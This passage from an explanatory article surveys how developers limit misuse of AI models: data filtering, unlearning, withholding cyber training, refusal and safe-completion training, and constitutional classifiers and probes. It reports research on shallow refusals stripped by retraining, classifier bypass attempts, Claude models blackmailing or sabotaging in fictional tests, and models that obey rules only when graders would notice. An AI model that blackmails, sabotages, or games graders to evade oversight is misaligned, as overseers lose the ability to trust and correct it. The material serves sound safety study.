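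Reversal of unlearning is less of a problem for hosted models, because the company controls any retraining. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for this setting. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model on harmful material, the company can apply unlearning afterwards, before anyone uses the model.

### Withholding specialised training

After pretraining, developers train models extensively on particular kinds of task. A developer that wants a model to be good at programming but not at cyberattacks can leave exploit-writing out of this training. The model keeps its general knowledge of security, so legitimate users should lose less than they would from filtering. However, a model that becomes good enough at programming may learn to write exploits anyway. Anthropic's recent models provide some evidence on this.

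When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported that it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them relative to its other abilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or say how well it worked. The personal blog jcmunera reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose release Anthropic had restricted. Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so some gap would have existed without a deliberate reduction, though the blog calls the gap intentional.

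Claude Opus 5, released in July, is a more informative example. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The natural comparison is Mythos 5. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic offers it only to trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

One of Anthropic's tests used about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. With all safeguards switched off, each model had to find a flaw without hints and get as far as it could towards exploiting it. Opus 5 found a flaw at 79.4% of the entry points and Mythos 5 at 80%. But Opus 5 produced 4 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13.

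| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: entry points where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits, from repeated attempts at 41 known flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

The comparison with Mythos 5 is encouraging for withholding the capability. Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate capabilities, and Opus 5's scores suggest that a model can improve at one without improving as much at the other. Opus 5 almost matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which defenders need most, but trails it at exploiting them, which matters most to attackers. The counts of 4 and 13 are small enough that chance may have played a part, but the larger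 tests show the same pattern. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate.

It is unclear how much of the gap came from withholding. Exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it, so a model that was slightly weaker overall would fall behind at exploitation first. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and may well be smaller. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes its weaker exploit-writing only partly to the missing training. But Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on several general tests, so overall weakness probably isn't the whole explanation.

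The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less encouraging. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber training from that model too. Yet between the two models, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 in the Chrome test and from 22 to 131 in the Firefox test. If neither model had specialised practice, general improvement was enough to raise exploit-writing ability from poor to competent.

The lag also doesn't apply to every kind of attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. The Opus 5 version completed one of these attacks from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts.

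Withholding is worth doing because it takes little effort and appears to hinder defenders little. But the evidence suggests that it only delays a capability, perhaps by no more than one generation of models. In addition to withholding, Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 5.

### What legitimate users lose

An early version of Li and colleagues' paper describes CUT, a forerunner of RMU that pushes representations toward a novice's knowledge instead of in a random direction. After CUT, a model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had unlearned too much, and warn that unlearning dual-use knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

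The results for filtering look better partly because of what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP, so a vaccine researcher can't tell from the results how much useful knowledge the filtered models lost. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, far more than a developer would want to remove in practice. They also say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

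Legitimate and harmful knowledge overlap even more in computer security. A programmer has to understand how the PHP bug described earlier works to patch it, and an attacker needs the same explanation to begin an exploit. Filtering every such explanation out of the training data would make the model worse at programming, while filtering out only finished exploits would leave in most of the knowledge an attacker needs. None of the filtering experiments above involved computer security, so their results may not carry over.

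One remedy is to keep two versions of the model. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and giving the original to approved security staff and virologists. Rathi and Radford suggest the same arrangement with a filtered model. They say the developer wouldn't have to pretrain twice, because it could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently. Removable modules are meant to achieve a similar result within a single model. All these arrangements depend on checking users, so they shut out honest people who can't prove what they do, such as students and amateur bug hunters.

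*Position* (2026) describes how alignment techniques can serve censorship. A keyword filter that can remove facts about pathogens can also remove a historical event, and a more sophisticated filter could remove a viewpoint. Censorship of public text can even affect models whose developers don't know about it. The risk of censorship is a good reason for developers to publish what they filter, but a weak reason to prefer discouragement, since the paper finds similar potential for abuse in post-training and in controls on a running model.

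### Knowledge from outside the model

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can paste them into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed each question to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model handles dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

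O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, so in these cases the model provides little uplift. This is reasonable when the attacker only needs a fact, but less convincing when the model can compare twenty papers and work out why an experiment failed, which most people who could find the papers can't do.

In computer security, a model gets much of what it needs from the task itself, by reading the source code, running the program, seeing where it crashes and trying again. A model that was excellent at this might learn to write an exploit without ever having seen one, as the progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training text that a filter has approved as harmless.

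A company that hosts its model can benefit from this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model, then letting it consult a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model would also have to reason at length about material it didn't know, which would give a classifier monitoring this reasoning more evidence of misuse.

### Whether a filtered model can recognise harm

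A model that knows nothing about a harm might fail to recognise requests for it. There is evidence for this in experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, where models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. They suggest that filtering training text works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm, which need no special knowledge.

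Rathi and Radford tested this worry on medical knowledge by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The researchers think it learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging harm. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

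Even with token filtering, the models struggled to distinguish one missing subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything in the missing field, but not to refuse some of it and discuss the rest with care. Most misuse patterns cover only part of a field, so a developer who wants to discourage them usually needs a model that can make the finer distinction.

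*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes teaching a model the dangerous material during further pretraining, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. In a randomised experiment that varied how accurate the fine-tuning answers were, models that retained more of the knowledge also refused more selectively. This gives some support to the worry that removing knowledge makes refusals less precise. But the method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so it is a poor choice for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

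### When each choice is better

The best reason to remove a capability is that the model's weights will be public, because classifiers and account checks then no longer apply and a little retraining removes refusals. Filtering the training data has the best record of withstanding such retraining, and unlearning on its own gives little protection. For a hosted model, discouraging misuse is the better default, partly because mistakes are easier to correct. If a classifier blocks too many incident responders, the company can adjust it in days, but if filtering removed too much, the company has to train the model further.

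The risk of catastrophic harm can justify removing a capability even from a hosted model. Filtering the training data gives the developer a separate safeguard, because a user who gets past the classifier still can't get the answer from the model. The loss to legitimate users is harder to justify when the harm is serious but limited and recoverable, as with most attacks on a single website.

Removal also makes more sense when few legitimate users need the knowledge. Only a small number of laboratories need detailed methods for making a pathogen more transmissible, whereas almost every software company needs to understand memory errors. Before a full training run, a developer can estimate the overlap between dangerous and legitimate knowledge by training a small model on filtered data and testing it on neighbouring subjects, including those, like virology, where the developer expects damage.

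A developer that can check its users can keep two versions of the model instead of choosing one policy for everyone. Otherwise, it has to weigh the harm the most dangerous users could do against the needs of all the others.

For exploit-writing on a hosted model, these considerations favour discouraging misuse over removing the capability, with withholding specialised exploit training as an easy extra step. A downloadable model with strong cyber skills is a much harder case. Refusals won't last, nobody has shown that filtering works for this skill, and successful removal would hurt defenders who need a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. The developer can still withhold specialised training and delay publishing the weights while defenders use a hosted version to find and patch flaws. If the remaining risk is too high, the only reliable option is not to publish the weights.

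## Training the model's own responses

A developer that leaves a dangerous skill in a hosted model can start by training how the model responds to requests for that skill. Unlike a system that only allows or blocks requests, a trained model can give a partial answer. OpenAI has described its methods in unusual detail and has changed them twice since GPT-4.

### Refusal training

To begin refusal training, the developer collects requests that its policy forbids, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the refusals. It also includes permitted requests with full answers, because a model trained only on refusals for a subject would learn to refuse the whole subject. For example, a training set on exploit-writing might pair "write a working exploit for this flaw" with a refusal and "explain how to patch this flaw" with instructions for patching it.

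Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying when it should. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, breaks good behaviour down into short statements about an answer, such as that it criticises the user's values or uses threatening language, and uses a language model to check whether each is true. The penalty depends on the kind of response the policy calls for, but insults are unacceptable in both a hard refusal, which is a brief "I can't help with that", and a soft refusal, such as a sympathetic reply to someone asking about suicide. OpenAI developed this method for GPT-4, according to Yuan and colleagues.

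A model trained this way is never shown the policy. It has to infer the rules from the examples and scores that the developer used the policy to choose. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes inefficient learning and badly placed boundaries to this. Suppose every forbidden request in the exploit-writing set contains the word "exploit" and no permitted request does. A model that refuses any request containing the word would then fit the examples perfectly, as would a model that refuses to write exploits. This may be partly why models refuse defenders who use the same vocabulary as attackers.

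### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI introduced it in December 2024 for o1, one of its first models to write out its reasoning before answering. The company starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. For each training request, it inserts the relevant part of the policy before the conversation, and the model reasons and answers with the policy in view. A second model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the policy from the remaining conversations and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that has the policy.

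The deletion matters because the saved reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the conversation, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce it. A developer could instead include the whole policy in every request, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this makes prompts long and answers slow, and that the model may still overlook the relevant part.

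In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. In its reasoning, o1 identified both the request and the disguise, considered the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refused. A model that had only learned to refuse certain wordings could easily have missed the request.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o and two rival models, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on one of these usually makes the other worse, so the result is impressive. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, could reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

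OpenAI did not release its policies or training examples. *STAR-1* (2025) provides an open version that developers without OpenAI's resources can try. It includes 1,000 training examples and a written policy for each of eight categories of harm. Each policy states an objective and gives rules for responding.

### Safe completion

With deliberative alignment, OpenAI's models reasoned about the policy but still had to choose between complying and refusing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced this choice with safe completion, in line with its new policy of judging whether an answer would meaningfully facilitate harm.

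Yuan and colleagues generate the fine-tuning examples much as in deliberative alignment. The difference is in the instructions, which tell the model to choose one of three ways to respond:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't rule it out;
- a refusal with redirection, which politely declines, briefly gives a reason and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely fulfil even part of the request.

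In cybersecurity, a model could directly answer a request to find and fix a flaw in source code. If a user asked how attackers exploit a newly published flaw, a safe completion could explain what the flaw allows, which versions have it and how to check whether a server has the patch, but leave out the exploit. The model would refuse a request for ransomware, perhaps offering to help plan backups.

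GPT-5's predecessor, o3, answered the fireworks question with all the electrical specifications. GPT-5 declined to give currents, battery types or resistances, and pointed to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier and a model of the circuit with symbols in place of numbers. Yuan and colleagues present this as a success for safe completion, though it reads much like a refusal with redirection. Safe completion helps an honest user more than a plain refusal would, but someone preparing a licensed display would still have to find the numbers elsewhere.

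A developer can also make refusals more useful without changing what the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

### How the reward works

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models read the request and the final answer, but not the reasoning, and each gives a score from 0 to 1.

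The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

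r = h × s

Multiplying the scores gives a clearly harmful answer a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Adding them would work much less well, because a harmful answer with *h* of 0.95 and *s* of 0 would total 0.95, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal with *h* of 0.1 and *s* of 1.

Here is an invented example, in which a user asks how to exploit a particular software flaw and the model tries four answers:

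| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working exploit | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| High-level explanation of the flaw and its fix | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed explanation that comes close to an exploit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The high-level explanation gets six times the reward of the bare refusal, so training pushes the model toward useful answers. But the detailed, borderline explanation gets an even higher reward, although a fully safe answer was available. With these helpfulness scores, it gets the highest reward whenever its safety score is above 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. If a stricter grader gave it a safety score of 0.6, its reward would be 0.54, and the high-level explanation would score higher. How much dangerous detail the model learns to include therefore depends on how severely the grader scores borderline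 content, and a developer can get this wrong even with a good policy.

The formula can also give the same average reward to consistent mild violations and occasional serious ones. Suppose the grader rates a certain style of answer fully safe four times out of five and scores it 0 the fifth time. With *h* at 0.9, the average reward is again 0.72. That rate of serious violations might be tolerable for questions about car theft, but not for questions about making a pathogen more transmissible. Squaring the safety score would reduce the reward for the steadily borderline answer to about 0.58, just below that of the high-level one. The style with occasional serious violations would still average 0.72, because squaring 0 and 1 changes nothing. To discourage it, the developer would need something like a negative reward for clear violations.

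### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe completion in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and training, except for the kind of safety training. The models in the other pair were released products. o3 had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had safe-completion training.

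The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Two-thirds concerned illicit activity, a category that includes cybercrime and biological weapons, and the rest concerned erotic content, hate or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, then graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

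GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Some of this gain may have come from differences other than the training method, since GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. In the controlled pair, which gives a cleaner comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. One would expect the method to help on dual-use prompts, because a model trained to refuse has to guess the user's intent.

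The one setback was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the controlled model with safe-completion training gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the one with refusal training. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe. An openly criminal request for an exploit would fall into this category, so a developer should check the category separately.

Helpfulness improved too, most of all on malicious prompts, where the safe answers of the controlled safe-completion model scored more than a point higher. The rating scale gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2, and one with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing the same requests more constructively. Gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small but statistically significant.

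The researchers also had a separate grader, without access to the policy, rate each unsafe answer by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages are shares of each model's unsafe answers. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, so the number of seriously harmful answers must have fallen by a larger proportion than their share did. However, in the controlled pair, safe completion only matched refusal training on biology safety, while raising helpfulness by about half a point. Much of GPT-5's improvement in biology safety may therefore have come from its other advantages over o3. The researchers favour another possibility, that stronger models learn safe completion better.

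To check the automatic grading, Yuan and colleagues had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them or what OpenAI's policy said.

| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
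| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also gave the safe-completion models the lowest safety rating less often, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the other. Because the automatic scores all depend on OpenAI's policy and graders, the reviewers' ratings make it less likely that the results merely reflect those. But the researchers chose reviewers for their record on general office work, so the ratings are better evidence of what the public considers safe than of what would help someone build a weapon.

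None of these tests measured misuse. The prompts came from real users, but the researchers didn't find out what anyone did with the answers, or whether someone who got a vague answer went elsewhere for the details. They also grouped cybersecurity with other illicit activity, so there is no separate result for exploit-writing. Safe completion may well suit exploit-writing less than biology, where an answer can become gradually less specific. Code is often useful to an attacker only if it works, which leaves less room for a partial answer.

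### Why trained refusals can be shallow

A trained refusal may depend on just its opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then added a refusal phrase to the start of answers from the base version of the same model, which had no safety training. The most effective phrase reduced its rate of harmful answers from about 69% to 2%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training that changes only how an answer begins can therefore be enough for a model to pass most tests.

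Qi and colleagues found evidence that this is largely what safety training does. They compared how the base and safety-trained versions of a model predicted each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Both stages of training allow this shortcut. The fine-tuning examples are refusals from the first word, because people don't naturally write an answer that gives half of a harmful procedure and then stops. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own answers, but once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful answer to penalise, so it gets little practice at stopping partway.

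As a result, once something gets the model past the usual opening of a refusal, little stops it from giving a harmful answer. This shallowness also helps explain why retraining removes refusals so quickly. When the researchers retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after only six updates to the weights, and the first few tokens changed most. The model is small and dates from 2023, so these figures shouldn't be applied to today's leading models.

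One way to make refusals deeper is to train the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which often made models more robust to some common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead orders the training data in stages. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. The effect was 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

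A model's internal activity can also show that an answer is harmful while the model keeps writing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupt an answer partway through, insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examine the model's internal state at that point. This state clearly distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, and does so better as the answer gets longer. A company that hosts its model could run this check at any point in an answer, but the check would offer little protection for a downloadable model.

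Deliberative alignment goes deeper than ordinary refusal training, but it doesn't completely replace the model's old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small open-weight models on safety reasoning written by seven other models. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, they generated eight answers to the same request, and in a substantial share of cases more than half were safe. The model could apparently answer safely but didn't do so consistently. During the unsafe answers, its internal state was also closer to that of the model before safety training.

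They used this to choose, from every eight answers, the one least like the original model's. Attacks succeeded about 28% to 35% less often, depending on the test. However, scores fell by about 8% on a school mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. Generating eight answers to every request also takes a lot of computation.

Training for other skills can also weaken refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied two open-weight models that had become strong at mathematics through further training on long chains of reasoning. The models gave harmful answers to between 29% and 45% of harmful requests, depending on the model and test. Disabling the neurons most specific to reasoning restored safe behaviour, but disabling a random 20% of neurons did not. The new skill had apparently masked the original safety training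 without removing it.

Disabling those neurons doesn't work as a remedy, because the model needs them to reason. The researchers instead trained small additions to a few layers so that the model's internal response to harmful requests resembled that of the copy with those neurons disabled. This made four reasoning models significantly safer without harming their reasoning. The method also worked on a medical model, so the problem isn't limited to mathematics. A developer who gives a finished model extra training in programming or security should therefore retest its refusals afterwards, even if the new material is harmless.

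### Training on the reasons behind rules

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI put more emphasis on teaching models why they should behave in certain ways. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. That month Anthropic published a constitution, a long description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic says in it that Claude should understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, though the document still contains some hard constraints on what Claude should never do.

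Teaching a model the reasons behind refusals is attractive for dual-use requests because no set of examples can cover every new flaw or laboratory technique. A model that has only seen refusals for web server exploits may not respond appropriately to a request for a medical device exploit. If it has learned why a working exploit does more harm than an explanation of the flaw, it can use that reason to decide how to respond.

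*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, although it addresses a different problem. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research to achieve their goals. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples of good behaviour, using extra instructions that led the model to explain its actions by discussing its values and ethics, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on the best version of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

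In another set of examples, quite unlike the tests, the user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. Three million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each draft to fit the constitution better, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

These tests measure what a model does on its own initiative, not whether it helps a malicious user, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. They don't show that a model trained on reasons would be better at distinguishing useful security explanations from dangerous ones.

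When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of the training in avoiding harm used ordinary chats, and the behaviour it taught didn't carry over well to agents that use tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to the same training chats, even though the requests didn't require tools, and misconduct fell substantially. A model trained to decline exploit requests in chat may therefore not decline them when it works as an agent on a server.

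Anthropic has also shown in a toy experiment that reasons can change what a model learns from identical examples. Researchers trained models on documents setting out one of two values, then trained all of them on the same preferences about cheese. When tested on unrelated subjects such as art and transport, each model favoured choices that fitted the value in its documents. Similarly, a model trained on refusals to write exploits could learn either "security is a dangerous subject" or "don't give attackers working tools". Explaining the reason first might steer the model towards the second.

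OpenAI has tried rewarding good character more broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training on only the usual data in 44 of 53 tests of safety and other good behaviour. It also kept more of its good behaviour when prompts pushed it towards harm, and after retraining on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The researchers say they can't yet tell what caused this resistance. If the resistance extends to deliberate misuse, this broad training could support narrower training on exploits or pathogens, but it doesn't specify which help should be permitted.

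In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm still includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

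It is too early to tell what difference this will make. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new document and that the company is exploring new training methods. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for dual-use requests, where the difficult cases are the ones that need explaining.

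*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that all training of this kind has a deeper problem, because graders can penalise only the violations they notice. A model that follows a rule only when a violation would be noticed therefore does at least as well in training as one that always follows it, and better whenever the grader misses something. Well-written reasoning about the policy doesn't show which kind of model produced it, because training also rewards such reasoning.

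The invented scores above show how this could happen. If the safety grader mistook the complete exploit for a safe answer, the exploit would earn a reward of 0.95, the highest in the table. This argument about incentives doesn't show how often real models learn to behave this way, though. Part of the argument also applies less to safe completion, because OpenAI's two reward models don't read the reasoning, although fine-tuning does teach the model to imitate it. As a remedy, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* suggests enforcing rules through a mechanism that is separate from the training reward and that nothing the model writes can affect.

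The need for other controls is even clearer when models act as agents, because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. OpenAI continues to use safe completion, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on it for agents. An agent can complete part of a job, for example by scanning a company's network and installing patches without running an exploit.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November, describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm them while staying within the scope that researchers set. This suits penetration testing better than general refusals do, because testers usually have permission to attack only some systems. But a model can't verify from a stated scope that the user has that permission. OpenAI therefore gives access to trusted defenders, monitors for misuse, and blocks high-risk activity.

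## Training a detector and deciding what follows a detection

A classifier can catch misuse that the model's training failed to prevent. Because it is separate from the model, the developer can retrain it without affecting the model's abilities. But misuse is so rare that even a good classifier's alarms are mostly false, so the developer has to choose a response that is acceptable when most of the people it affects are innocent.

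### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's method starts from a list of rules in plain language, which the company calls a constitution (separate from the one that describes how Claude should think and behave). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for both forbidden and permitted content. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. They found the rules for permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal. For exploit-writing, a developer might forbid code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, but permit explaining how a published flaw works or writing a patch for it.

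A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model wrote requests covering the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them in ways that kept their meaning, so the labels stayed correct. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and they added ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

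They fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because a single high estimate can stop an answer, the researchers gradually moved during training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of disguise all improved detection at a fixed rate of false positives.

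The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding certain limits on false positives. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations. A developer that fears a single missed attack could be catastrophic might instead fix the detection rate first and accept whatever over-refusal follows.

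Lowering the threshold further creates a safety margin, which also limits the damage when someone evades the classifier. Anthropic explains that many evasions are narrow and shift the boundary only slightly. If the margin is wide, the requests that such an evasion lets through are probably still harmless.

Developers can use the errors a classifier makes in use to retrain it. After a miss, the developer can add the attack and variations on it to the training data. After a false alarm, the developer has to work out whether the classifier misapplied a sound rule or the rule itself covers too much, because more examples near the boundary will fix only the first problem. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment before it produced new training data.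 It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still reacted to harmful and dual-use research.

### The first generation

The 2025 prototype was hard to bypass but impractical. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the guarded model to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, and none got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

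An improved version had a much longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. When set up to guard against chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers had not tested this version, so the evidence for its robustness is weaker. The rise in refusals was also more noticeable on chemistry questions. Even when the average increase over all traffic is small, most of the added refusals can fall on a small group of users, such as chemistry teachers.

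Even an imperfect classifier may hinder an attacker who needs many correct answers. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of producing such an answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues give a similar calculation, but only as an illustration. In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has found one way past a classifier can often use it again.

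### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question that prompted it. The first generation of classifiers judged questions and answers separately, which left a gap attackers could use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of that gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation so far. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

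The researchers then reduced the compute required by using two stages. A lightweight classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a more accurate one, which made the decision. The first stage could raise many false alarms because an alarm led only to a closer check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, though its first stage checks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of an attack.

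In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, the same representations that unlearning methods alter. The probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

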